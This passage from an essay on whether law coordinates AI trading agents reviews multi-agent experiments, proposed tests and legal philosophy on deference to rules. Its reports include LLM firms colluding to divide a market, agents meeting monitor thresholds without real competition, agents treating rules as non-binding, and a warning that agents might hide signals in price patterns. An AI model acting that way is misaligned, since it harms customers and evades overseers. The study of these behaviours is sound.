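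The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that hit a marked offender received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third had the same taboo and a second one against eating a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a *silly rule*.

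Agents did better when the poisonous berry was taboo, because they could avoid it for fear of punishment without understanding that it was poisonous. Adding the silly rule helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and it improved results in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. More taboos led to more violations, which gave agents more chances to learn to recognize and punish them.

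The payoffs show why that practice was valuable. An agent gains 15 points for hitting a marked agent and loses 20 for hitting an innocent one, so using the beam raises its score only if more than about 57% of its hits land on marked agents. A beginner that cannot tell the two apart scores higher by not punishing at all. Until others punish reliably, an agent also has little reason to obey the rules.

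This is evidence that a rule can be useful to a group even when what it requires has no value in itself. However, the benefit came from learning, not from expectations about which of several equilibria the others would choose. Language models can already read a rule, so they may need less of this learning.

An earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors suggests a benefit that might last longer. Silly rules that placed little burden on agents gave them more opportunities to see whether their group was still enforcing its rules. Similarly, a supplier that sees a marketplace penalise a wrongly formatted invoice gets some evidence of whether the marketplace would also penalise cheap wood.

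Köster and colleagues left out two difficulties that traders would face. The environment marked offenders, so the agents never had to choose between competing authorities or interpret a vague standard. It also rewarded them for punishing correctly, so the free-riding problem hardly arose. In the boycott model, a buyer who punishes gives up a profitable order and must expect a later benefit.

### A prohibition and a fine

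A simulated market offers the most direct comparison between stating a rule and enforcing it. The rule bans collusion, which pricing software can learn without being told to. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing was introduced in 2017.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that made the same two products. In each round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and a larger total supply lowered the price. Economists call this a *Cournot market*. Each model was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and the firms could not message each other.

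The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, whose published figures show why the firms had an incentive to collude. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each had the lower cost for a different product. Each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit sold. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about $1,444 a round and customers pay about $63 a unit. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, each earns $1,800 and customers pay $70. A firm could gain another $200 in one round by entering its rival's market, but it would risk losing $356 in every later round if the rival retaliated, so the firms can keep the market divided without discussing it.

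Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each of three conditions 90 times. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and dividing the market, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, a program watched the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions from a published schedule. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's, with advice on how to recover good standing.

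The collusion score ran from 0 to 4. It measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rule | Prohibition in the prompt | Published rule with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

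The prohibition had no reliable effect. The average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but for pairs of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs per combination, some of this may be chance. The regime with sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. By Lin's figures, a firm that divides the market earns $1,800 a round, $356 more than it would by competing. A 35% fine would cost it $630, enough to remove the incentive to divide the market if the firm is fined in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine would remove the incentive if imposed in about 20% of rounds.

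Publishing this schedule was rarely enough to prevent enforcement. The monitoring program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all, with the first sanction taking effect around the fifth round on average. This suggests that enforcement accounted for much of the effect. The experiment cannot show how much, though, because the notices in the sanctions condition also included advice to diversify and information about how the regulator was treating each firm's rival. The bare prohibition included neither, and firms in that condition were not told that their rival had received the same text. Separating these effects would require a condition with the same public notices and no fines.

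The result is also weaker evidence about competition than it appears, because the monitoring program penalised specialisation and market concentration, the same two features the researchers used to measure success. A firm could therefore improve its score by making a little more of its second product while keeping prices high. Average profit fell by 16%, but part of that was due to the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing properly.

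They were also testing their own system. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues that capable agents may treat rules in ordinary language as non-binding when the rules stand in the way of a goal. The experiment fits that argument, though its models were small and are no longer current.

The failure of the bare prohibition is weak evidence against McAdams's theory, which concerns parties who have not yet settled on an outcome. In the Cournot market, the firms had often already found an outcome that both preferred to competition, and the rule required them to give it up for the benefit of customers. The experiment is therefore much more relevant to the supplier tempted to swap oak for cheaper wood than to the agents arguing over a late delivery.

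### Testing law against advice

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which AI agents receive the same message once as law and once as advice. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether law works as a focal point for them.

Two studies come close to testing whether AI agents coordinate on shared rules. In *LLawCo* (2026), agents in simulated environments follow written "laws" of teamwork, such as "Begin with a Plan". When the researchers replaced that law with "Prioritize Immediate Action", an agent that had been about to message its partner went exploring instead. A written principle can therefore change what an agent does, but the agent may simply have been following an instruction. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents in a simulated conflict used public messages to make peace the obvious choice. GPT-5 Mini, for example, repeatedly announced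 that it would do nothing that period. Communication reduced war overall, though some agents used it to argue openly for striking first. The agents produced these signals themselves, without a lawmaker.

A direct test could adapt McAdams and Nadler's experiments to the late-delivery dispute. Agents would be paired, preferably with one from a different developer, and each would choose once whether to insist or yield, without communicating. The dispute would take place in an invented country, so that neither model could rely on real law. Half the pairs would play the Hawk/Dove version, with a standoff costing each firm $45,000, and half the prisoner's dilemma version, with a standoff costing $20,000.

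Some pairs would receive no message. The others would read in half the runs that the seller bears losses from port closures, and in the other half that the buyer does. The message would come from a random draw, a trade magazine's advice or a statute. All the agents would also read that no court or official will act on it. Half of the agents who received a message would learn that the other agent had received it too, and half would learn that the other agent had not.

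The private messages are meant to detect models that follow the law out of obedience rather than because of what they expect the other side to do. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, so a model might yield to follow a statute even if its counterpart doesn't know about the statute. The prisoner's dilemma provides a second check, as it did for McAdams and Nadler, because what an agent expects the other side to do gives it no reason to yield in that game.

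The researchers would also ask a separate copy of each agent how likely the other side is to insist. The theory requires agents to act on their expectations. An agent would be doing so if it yielded in Hawk/Dove only when the copy's estimate passed the 50% threshold, and yielded at lower estimates when a standoff carried a larger loss.

The theory would gain support if public messages moved both agents towards their assigned roles in Hawk/Dove, while private messages and messages in the prisoner's dilemma had much less effect. The agents' estimates of each other's behaviour should change too. If the statute coordinated the agents better than the magazine did, law would have some extra power to coordinate. If they did equally well, focal points would work for AI agents, but a trade magazine could supply them as well as a legislature could.

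The theory would lose support if public messages failed to change the agents' estimates or their choices in Hawk/Dove. If the statute had just as much effect when agents received it privately, or when they played the prisoner's dilemma, that would suggest they were simply obeying it. An owner might still value an obedient agent, but its behaviour would not show that law had created shared expectations.

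Models may be so accommodating that they nearly always yield, as GPT-oss-120B's behaviour at the Bargaining Table suggests. In that case, the researchers should check whether the side that the rule favours starts to insist. Hadfield and Koh point out that models have learned from economics textbooks, so a model might recognise Hawk/Dove and recite the standard answer. Describing the dispute in ordinary commercial language would make that less likely. The researchers should also swap the order and labels of the options, and change only one feature of the message at a time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly varies a partner's message and last move while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

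The cat experiment may have had too few participants, but researchers can easily do more runs with AI agents. About 800 runs per condition should usually be enough to detect a message effect that is 10 percentage points larger in Hawk/Dove than in the prisoner's dilemma. But researchers can learn little about other models from a thousand runs of the same two, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also treated each combination of models as a single observation. They had only six combinations, and even with all six in agreement the p-value was 0.031, so a direct test should include more combinations.

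Some of the pairs should also include a person. Aharon and colleagues found that people and models notice different things, so a statute that coordinates two AI agents might fail to coordinate an AI agent and a human sales manager.

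## Why law and not protocols, contracts or developers' rules

The case for law depends on whether it coordinates AI agents better than the alternatives would. These include technical protocols, a marketplace's terms, the rules that AI developers write for their own models, and deals that agents strike on the spot.

### Five ways to settle who pays

A rule can settle who pays when a storm closes the port and the chairs arrive late only if it is common knowledge among the agents and any human managers involved. It also has to be the only rule available, since otherwise each side will pick the one that favours it. It should cover events nobody foresaw, because contracts have no terms for those. People outside the deal will care whether the rule protects them. And if one party can change the rule alone, it may do so as soon as the port closes.

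| | Common knowledge? | Only answer? | Reaches unforeseen events? | Protects outsiders? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted law** | Public, but many people don't know it | Usually, within one legal system | Yes, through courts, but slowly | It can | Legislatures and courts |
| **Protocols** | Among the systems that use them | No, several compete | No | No | The engineers and firms that maintain them |
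| **Platform terms** | Among the platform's users | Only on that platform | If the platform decides disputes | Rarely | The platform |
| **Developers' rules** | Only in part | No, each developer has its own | Through the model's own judgment | They can restrain the model, but give victims no claim | The developer |
| **Direct bargaining** | Between the two parties | Once they agree | Only through a new deal | No | The parties together |

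Enacted law does poorly on some of these tests. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want developers to design AI systems around law but concede that legal responses to new technology are often reactive and therefore ineffective. Law's advantage is that a court can decide a case that no legislator imagined, and the decision guides later cases. Law also covers people who never agreed to anything. If the two agents make up for lost time by skipping a fire-safety test on the chairs, that may suit both firms, but a customer whose chair catches fire can still sue.

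Protocols are more familiar to AI agents than any statute, because two agents cannot exchange messages without a shared protocol. But protocols mostly govern the form of a transaction. Tomašev and colleagues call communication protocols necessary but not sufficient for large agent markets, which also need reliable authentication and billing. Together, these would establish who sent an invoice and how to pay it, but not who bears a loss from a closed port.

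The firms could end the argument with a *smart contract*, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. It would pay the supplier in full if the chairs arrived by 1 May and deduct $30,000 if they didn't. But it would also deduct the $30,000 if the chairs were late because the retailer's own warehouse had turned the lorry away, unless someone had coded that exception.

A marketplace's terms can do almost everything for its members that a default legal rule does. If both firms trade through a marketplace whose terms place port losses on the seller, each agent can look up the rule and expect the other to follow it, and the marketplace can expel a firm that refuses. Its staff can decide unforeseen cases, probably faster than a court. But the terms don't help a retailer and a supplier that met elsewhere, and the operator can usually rewrite them, perhaps in favour of whichever side brings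 it more business.

AI developers publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Kolt and colleagues raise two objections to these documents that bear on coordination. Outsiders often cannot see the rules and system prompts that a developer uses in a live product, so a sales agent may not know what instructions the purchasing agent has from its developer. The published principles can also be very broad. An instruction to uphold fairness, with a few examples, would support either firm's position on the chairs. Kolt and colleagues also object that companies write these documents with little public input, but that is a concern about democracy, since a rule can coordinate people whoever wrote it.

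The leading developers could fix this faster than a legislature could, because there are so few of them. If three or four agreed on a rule for port delays, most agents might follow it within weeks. But the rule would bind only their own models, and the traders it affected would have no vote on it. Developers' documents already rely on law, too. OpenAI's document requires its models to comply with applicable laws, so an agent that follows it still has to find out what the law is.

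### Agents that can talk

Schelling's respondents needed a focal point, Grand Central Station, because they could not communicate with each other. AI agents can exchange thousands of messages before a manager has read the first, and then sign a contract. Tomašev and colleagues foresee *high-frequency negotiation*, similar to high-speed share trading, in which assistants bargain ever faster to get better deals for their users. If two agents can agree on who pays, they seem not to need a focal point.

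Talk does not remove the conflict over who yields, however. In the Hawk/Dove game, the purchasing agent gains if the sales agent expects it to insist, whether or not it will. It therefore has reason to announce that it will insist in either case, so the sales agent learns nothing from the announcement. The sales agent has reason to send the same message back, and exchanging more messages doesn't change either agent's incentives.

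But agents that can talk can do better than make threats by tossing a digital coin that neither controls and letting whoever loses the toss bear the loss. The result is as self-enforcing as the default rule, and each firm earns 1 point on average, even a firm that only sells and would get nothing under the seller-pays rule. So law adds little if two agents are willing to toss a coin.

The two agents first have to agree on which coin to use. The purchasing agent might propose one weighted 70 to 30 in its favour. That would give the supplier 0.6 points on average, still more than the 0.5 it can expect without any rule. The sales agent can propose the reverse, and then they are arguing about the odds. They may well settle on an even coin because it is the obvious compromise, but then the even coin is itself a focal point.

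A default rule also affects negotiations that never reach a court. If the purchasing agent expects the seller-pays rule to prevail when talks fail, it has little reason to settle the matter by a fair coin toss. In McAdams and Nadler's contract experiment, students were less likely to hold out for their own terms when a default rule favoured the other side, even though the rule did not bind them.

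Binding contracts are more powerful than talk. In 2022, Haupt and co-authors studied software agents, trained by reinforcement learning, that could propose contracts to one another. A contract moved reward from one agent to another under conditions fixed in advance. They proved that if agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats gives the group its highest total reward. They also tested the method in simulations of traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource.

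Real traders seldom meet those conditions. The simulation carries out every contract automatically, but the retailer may need a court or a marketplace to make the supplier pay. Real agents cannot observe everything, such as whether another port had room, and they cannot write a term for an event that neither has imagined. They can sign a new contract after the port closes, but by then they have a $30,000 loss to allocate, which is another Hawk/Dove game.

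The theorem also covers only the rewards of the agents in the game. In the Cournot market, each firm could gain an extra $200 in one round by entering its rival's market. A contract that made a firm pay its rival $300 for doing so would remove that incentive and make collusion more stable. Both firms would gain from signing it, and their customers would keep paying the higher price. Competition law protects the customers, because under it courts in many countries refuse to enforce such a contract.

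Fast communication makes this problem worse. In the companion paper to the Cournot experiment, Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents that seem well behaved when tested alone can end up colluding when they interact. They might also hide signals to one another in price patterns, timing or product descriptions. So even though communication weakens the case for using law to settle disputes between two willing traders, it strengthens the case for rules that protect everyone else.

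### Agents built on the same model

Two agents may also coordinate without law or communication because they run on the same model. Asked whether the buyer or the seller should bear the loss from a closed port, two copies will often reason their way to the same answer. Suppose each copy independently concludes 90% of the time that the seller should pay, and acts on its conclusion. In 9% of disputes, each will then insist that the other's firm pay, the same rate as if each followed a published rule 90% of the time.

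This works only if the situation gives the copies different roles. In the late delivery, one is the buyer and the other is the seller. In a dispute without different roles, copies that reason identically make the same choice, so if one insists, the other does too. Their owners' instructions can also lead the copies to different conclusions. A copy told to protect the seller's margins may find reasons for the buyer to pay that the other copy never considers.

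Each agent also has to know that the other runs on the same model. If four models had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, two agents that met at random would share a model only 30% of the time. A registered agent's certificate could show which model it runs on, but in the other 70% of cases the certificate would only confirm that the two models differ, and it would not help an agent dealing with a human sales manager.

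### Legal monoculture

Copies of one model also share their mistakes. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that misreads 5% of new legal rules. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about five will misread any given rule, and their firms will likely find out when those agents clash with the other 95. If all 100 agents use the same model, they will all misread the same 5% of rules, and no clash between them will reveal the mistakes.

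That is a problem because law improves through disputes. Kolt and colleagues describe how parties test a rule's meaning in court, and how the precedents gradually make the law more complete. If every agent interprets "avoidable delay" the same way, a judge may never rule on what it means. The agents will have coordinated, but perhaps on a reading that the legislature never intended and that costs sellers money every time.

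*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers AI agents that help make law as well as follow it. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions. Kolt expects most such agents to run on a handful of models, because the leading models perform notably better than others. An agent that drafts a statute and another that drafts a judgment about it could then have the same underlying values and quirks. He calls this risk *legal monoculture*. Legal doctrine would reflect a small and biased sample of views, and would be brittle because seemingly separate agents would make the same errors.

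Kolt's argument is a forecast, and he does not measure how similarly today's models interpret law. But if the forecast is right, the developer of a popular model would have unusual power. It could change how thousands of firms read the seller-pays rule overnight by updating the model, perhaps without realising it, whereas a court that changes its reading normally publishes its reasons. Models may also influence their own rules. Kolt points out that several Claude models helped write Claude's constitution, along with five Anthropic employees.

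AI could also make law less useful as a focal point. Kolt warns that agents might produce rules faster than people can learn them, and that rules that adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity people expect of law. He already sees such rules in online communities of AI agents. A rule on port losses that changed every hour with the weather might be efficient, but a human manager could not rely on it. Two agents that checked it at different times could each conclude that the other side must pay.

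The problem of shared models affects law too. If most agents learn what a statute means from the same model, much of their coordination comes from that model, even though they all cite the statute. Law remains a separate source of coordination only if doubtful cases reach someone outside the models, such as a human judge or jury, who can correct the models' reading.

### Markets designed for agents

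Governments and firms could design the market to prevent disputes instead of leaving them to the courts. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term *sandbox economy* for linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Such an economy can emerge by accident or by design, and how much it affects the human economy can vary. They favour deliberate design, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse. A separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money, might stop such a crash from spreading.

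They suggest auctions for settling conflicts between agents. In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares more about being near the beach, and the other about public transport. One assistant gives way and receives a payment in the agents' currency, which it can spend on something more important to its user. Everyone could start with an equal amount of the currency, so that wealth would not decide the result. Under a fairness test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own after the auction.

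When the parties value something differently, an auction can be better than a fixed default rule at deciding who yields. It could also work for the chairs, if the agents bid for the right to avoid the $30,000 loss and the winner pays its bid to the other firm. Bidding should stop at about $15,000, which splits the loss equally. A split is not self-enforcing in Hawk/Dove, but a marketplace that holds both firms' money can enforce it.

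Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might bid better even with equal budgets. The auctions also include only people with agents in the market, so people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other protection.

Tomašev and colleagues do not propose their agent markets as a substitute for law. Automated monitors would enforce basic rules, automated adjudicators could temporarily freeze a transaction, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. But they accept that this oversight would not by itself settle who is liable, and they recommend new legal frameworks for that. They also expect any agent currency to operate within financial regulation, and suggest that the law might ban dealings with unregistered agents.

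*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building more of the legal system into the technology. Each agent would have a non-transferable digital token tied to its mandate and record, so that it could not escape its liabilities by moving to a new platform. Decentralised arbitrators would settle disputes at machine speed, and their decisions would remain enforceable across platforms and borders.

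Chaffer and colleagues compare this to maritime law, which has for centuries held ships themselves liable, even when their owners are distant or unknown. But a ship's liability helps a creditor because a court can seize the ship in port. A private marketplace can seize only what it holds. If the supplier has deposited $8,000 and loses a $30,000 ruling, the retailer must ask an ordinary court for the other $22,000, and that court will decide whether to recognize the ruling.

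Chaffer and colleagues also want to preserve several sources of authority. That could bring back the original problem, since the two firms might belong to private systems with different rules on port delays, and someone would then have to decide which system governs. Courts already do this for ordinary contracts, although legal systems can also conflict.

Private rules could still handle much of the daily coordination. Two firms that always trade on the same well-run marketplace may rarely need to consult a statute. Law is much harder to replace when traders have no marketplace in common, or when their deal harms someone who never agreed to the marketplace's terms.

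## From coordination to deference: the argument, premise by premise

Even if law can coordinate AI agents, it doesn't follow that they should obey a law they judge mistaken. An argument for that stronger conclusion needs five steps:

1. AI agents and the people they deal with face many coordination problems.
2. A public legal rule solves such a problem if most parties follow it.
3. No rival, such as a protocol or a marketplace's terms, solves it as well.
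4. The parties lose this benefit if each agent follows the rule only when it agrees with it.
5. Agents should therefore defer to law whatever its merits.

The first three premises are factual, and each holds only within limits. The dispute over the late chairs is a coordination problem, but a supplier's temptation to swap oak for cheaper wood is not. With the payoffs used so far, a rule coordinates two agents only if each thinks the other is more likely than not to follow it. Law's advantage over its rivals is clearest when traders share no marketplace or when their deal could harm outsiders. Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on premise 4 and on the step from premise 4 to deference.

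### Following a rule only when one agrees with it

Agents that judge each rule for themselves can do worse than agents with no rule. Suppose the seller-pays rule is in force, and each agent follows the rule only when it approves of the result. Purchasing agents approve in 90% of disputes and sales agents in 60%. If their judgments are independent, the purchasing agent approves and the sales agent doesn't in 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of disputes, and each of these ends in a standoff. Without a rule, 25% of disputes ended in a standoff. With McAdams and Nadler's payoffs, the average score falls from 0.5 points to 0.28.

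Premise 4 still overstates the danger, because occasional disagreement does little harm. If both sides approved in 95% of disputes, standoffs would fall to about 5% and the average payoff would be about 0.9 points, close to the 1 point from perfect compliance.

The premise also leaves out agents that predict what their counterpart will do and choose the best reply, rather than judging a rule on its merits or deferring to it. The supplier's managers may think the seller-pays rule is absurd. But if their sales agent expects the purchasing agent to insist on it, the sales agent will yield without deferring to anyone, because bearing the loss costs $30,000 and a standoff costs $45,000.

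### Conventions and commands

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a population could behave like this. Roughly, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if almost everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do, and if all this is common knowledge. Drivers can keep right without having an opinion on which side is better or respecting whoever made the choice.

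Lewis's theory fits the driving example better than the chair sale. In the equilibria he had in mind, nobody would gain if any one person, oneself or someone else, acted differently. A driver who keeps right wants everyone else to keep right too. Under the seller-pays rule, the supplier has a reason to yield, but it would gain $15,000 if the purchasing agent unexpectedly yielded as well and split the loss. The supplier therefore has no reason to want the purchasing agent to follow the rule.

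Some legal philosophers hoped that coordination could explain why law binds people. *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function* (Gans, 1981) starts from the idea that legal rules are binding norms, not just descriptions of what people do, and uses Lewis's work on coordination to account for this. The legal philosopher Leslie Green became a leading critic of this approach, beginning with *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (Green, 1983).

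The main objection to it is that the reason to conform comes from what other people will do, and the law is only evidence of that. If a reliable survey showed that purchasing agents always insist after port closures, the sales agent would have the same reason to yield even without a statute. If the survey showed that they never insist, whatever the statute, the need to coordinate would give the sales agent no reason to yield. McAdams and Nadler's students followed a spinner 65% of the time, though they had no duty to obey it.

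The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) points out that people produce a form of social order by adjusting their behaviour to prices, yet a market is not a legal system. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought law should work more like a market. Ideally, he wrote, law "provides merely additional information to be taken into account" by whoever is deciding. An agent built on Hayek's model would consult statutes much as it consults prices, which could be enough for coordination but is not deference.

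### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of what deference would add. He distinguished first-order reasons, the ordinary reasons for and against an act, from second-order reasons, which are reasons to act or not to act on first-order ones. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. For Raz, a binding legal duty combines a reason to do what the law requires with an exclusionary reason to set aside some of the reasons against doing it.

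The sales agent, for example, has two reasons to refuse the reduction. Refusing might save $30,000, and its managers think the buyer should pay because the buyer chose the port. If the seller-pays rule gives an exclusionary reason that covers such arguments, the agent leaves the argument about the port out of its decision however strong it is, whereas a strong enough argument could outweigh the rule if the rule were only a weighty reason on the other side.

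The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a duty typically excludes at least convenience and ordinary preference from consideration, but other reasons can still count and may outweigh the duty. For example, the agent could still consider that granting the reduction would leave the supplier unable to pay for an urgent safety recall.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His best-known answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that an authority is legitimate for people if they would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Coordination is a standard example. The sales agent may know far more about ports than any legislator, but that knowledge doesn't help it guess whether the buyer will insist.

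On this view, authority varies with the person and the subject. People must also be able to know when an authority passes the test, and Placani (2021) doubts this is feasible. An AI agent would face the same difficulty, because to decide whether to defer it would have to compare its own record of guessing with the results of following the law, perhaps in a trade it has just entered.

Several critics think exclusion is the wrong model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Regan accepts that exclusionary reasons exist but denies that it is ever reasonable to exclude valid reasons entirely. Frederick Schauer and Massimo Renzo propose a rebuttable presumption in favour of excluding them. David Enoch argues that a directive merely changes the facts in a way that triggers reasons people already had. His account fits the late delivery well, because a new statute makes buyers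 more likely to insist, and suppliers already had a reason to avoid standoffs.

Exclusion could still help two agents predict each other. The sales agent may suspect that the purchasing agent finds the rule unfair and won't insist on it. The purchasing agent may suspect that the sales agent thinks this, and so on. The merits of the rule then affect the outcome even if neither agent cares about them. If each knows that the other sets the merits aside, neither has to guess what the other thinks of the rule.

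### A polluted river

Raz denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law, even in a good society with a just legal system. Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, challenges this view with Raz's own example of a river that stays clean only if enough people stop polluting it. Raz accepted that everyone has a moral reason to help, and that law can show each person what to contribute. But he thought this reason came entirely from the practice of cooperation, and that it made no moral difference whether the practice began with a law, a campaign by enthusiasts or a spontaneous change of habit.

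Finnis replies that people of good will may disagree about what to do with the river. They could ban pollution, let everyone dump waste for free, charge for dumping and spend the money on clean drinking water, or allow limited dumping under supervision. If a quarter of the population prefers each scheme and complies only with its favourite, no scheme that restricts or charges for dumping will bring much benefit. Finnis argues that a group can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. Since people will not agree on the best scheme, they need to agree on who will choose one.

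Law is well suited to this because it has what he calls general salience. It offers a public answer to every coordination problem, so people needn't find a new focal point each time. Two agents that look to law for the rule on port closures can also look there for the rule on defective goods, without first arguing over whether to consult a trade magazine or last year's custom.

Finnis also imagines a farmer who thinks a ban on pollution is bad for the country and for his farm. The law still gives him sufficient reason to stop polluting, which neither a campaign nor a growing habit among his neighbours would do. The same legal system protects his buildings, makes customers pay for his produce and supports farm prices. Since he has accepted these benefits, he should in fairness accept the burdens too, rather than obey only the laws he likes.

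This argument from fairness goes well beyond coordination. The farmer may gain by polluting whatever his neighbours do, which makes his problem closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Finnis accepts that the game theorist's model of coordination doesn't fit, because in that model nobody has a reason to depart from a solution once everyone knows it. He uses "coordination problem" more broadly, for any situation in which many people could gain significantly by acting together, share enough interests to want to, and need to settle on a pattern. He considers Green's criticism irrelevant to this broader idea.

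Coordination in the narrow sense gives the sales agent a reason to conform but leaves little need for authority. The broader sense creates much more need for authority, but much of the reason to accept that authority then comes from fairness, and fairness applies to AI agents only indirectly. The purchasing agent has no farm for the law to protect, but the retailer benefits from the law, so the retailer would be acting unfairly if it sent out an agent that ignored inconvenient rules.

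### Changing the rule

Finnis's point about choosing a scheme is a better reply to the objection that law is only evidence. Evidence of what other agents do comes from the past, but lawmakers can change what those agents do next. Suppose a legislature replaces the seller-pays rule with a buyer-pays rule. Agents that predict only from past disputes will still expect buyers to insist, and if every agent does this, the old rule survives in practice. But if more than half of purchasing agents yield as soon as the new rule takes effect, sales agents do better by insisting, and the agents that only predict will then follow those that defer.

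Such a change doesn't always require deference. The players in Bohnet and Cooter's experiment moved to a new equilibrium after an announcement, perhaps because they expected one another to react to it. But a core of agents that defer would make the change more reliable.

Deference can also prevent standoffs when agents predict badly. A standoff happens only when both agents insist, so if sales agents always yield under the seller-pays rule, there will be no standoffs, even if purchasing agents have no idea what to expect. But a supplier loses $15,000 whenever the buyer was going to yield too, because the supplier could have insisted and paid nothing.

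These advantages justify a limited form of exclusion. Once a rule is in force, an agent has good reason to set aside its own view of which workable rule would have been best. It should not set aside evidence that other traders ignore the rule, because a rule that traders ignore no longer coordinates them. Coordination also gives the agent no reason to disregard serious harm that the rule causes. Premises 1 to 4 therefore support deference about which of several workable rules to follow, a much weaker conclusion than deference regardless of the law's merits.

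### The gap

Even a good policy of deference gives wrong answers in some cases. In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) describes a gap between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require.

Suppose the seller-pays rule has no exception for buyers that chose a dangerous port against the seller's advice. In 50 of every 1,000 disputes, breaking the rule would be better by $10,000, after counting any damage to the rule. In the other 950, following it would be better by the same amount. An agent that judges each dispute correctly 90% of the time will break the rule rightly in 45 disputes and wrongly in 95. It does $500,000 worse than an agent that always obeys. The lawmaker therefore has reason to demand obedience every time, though an agent has reason to disobey in the 50 exceptional disputes.

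Alexander argues that an agent can have reason to trust lawmakers' general rule over its own judgment of the case. Lawmakers make mistakes too, but they may have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. A legislature can look at thousands of port closures, for instance, while a sales agent sees one invoice and has a stake in it.

Alexander accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that it may be right to punish people for breaking a good rule for good reasons. Forgiving every justified breach may encourage too many breaches by people who wrongly believe, or pretend to believe, that theirs are justified. But officials find it hard to punish someone they think acted correctly. Alexander mentions making punishment more automatic as one way around this. Software could do this by suspending an agent's registration after any breach, and it would then punish the 45 justified breaches along with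 the 95 mistakes.

Adding an exception for justified breaches does not help. If agents could break the rule whenever they had better reasons to, even after counting the damage a breach does to the rule, they would still have to make the judgments the rule was meant to replace. Schauer's presumption reduces the conflict between the rule and the balance of reasons but does not remove it. Suppose agents may break the rule only when doing so is better by more than $20,000. If a breach would be better by $12,000, they must obey even though the balance of reasons favours the breach.

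Coordination narrows the gap in another way. Alexander and Sherwin (1994), in *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, observe that once lawmakers announce a rule, any breach undercuts its coordinating effect, so obeying is right in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't be. They think the gap remains as long as the rule has some purpose beyond coordination. The seller-pays rule might have such a purpose if lawmakers chose it because sellers can usually insure against port closures more cheaply than buyers. A dispute in which the buyer could have insured more cheaply could then fall into the gap.

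### One policy for many copies

Alexander and Sherwin argue that a rule works best if people treat it as giving the right answer in every case. They call this a kind of lie, because lawmakers know that the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. People could avoid the lie by committing in advance to a rule they know to be imperfect. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, considers whether that works. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that people can rationally act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the habit of not reconsidering serves them well in the long run.

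Sherwin replies that this works only if people avoid thinking about the evidence in front of them. She borrows W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea, where it sinks with its passengers. Similarly, she argues, someone with evidence that a rule is wrong in this case should form a belief about whether it is. Once they conclude that they should break the rule, it is no longer rational to obey, even on Bratman's theory. Sherwin concludes that commitment does not close the gap, though some philosophers deny that people have a duty to think about such evidence.

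She and Alexander were writing about people, and the following extension of their argument to AI agents is not theirs. A developer can choose an agent's policy before any dispute arises and judge it by its total results. In the example, a policy of always obeying the rule beats case-by-case judgment by $500,000 per 1,000 disputes. The developer need not tell the agent that the rule is always right, or rely on officials to punish justified breaches, because the agent will obey if the training works.

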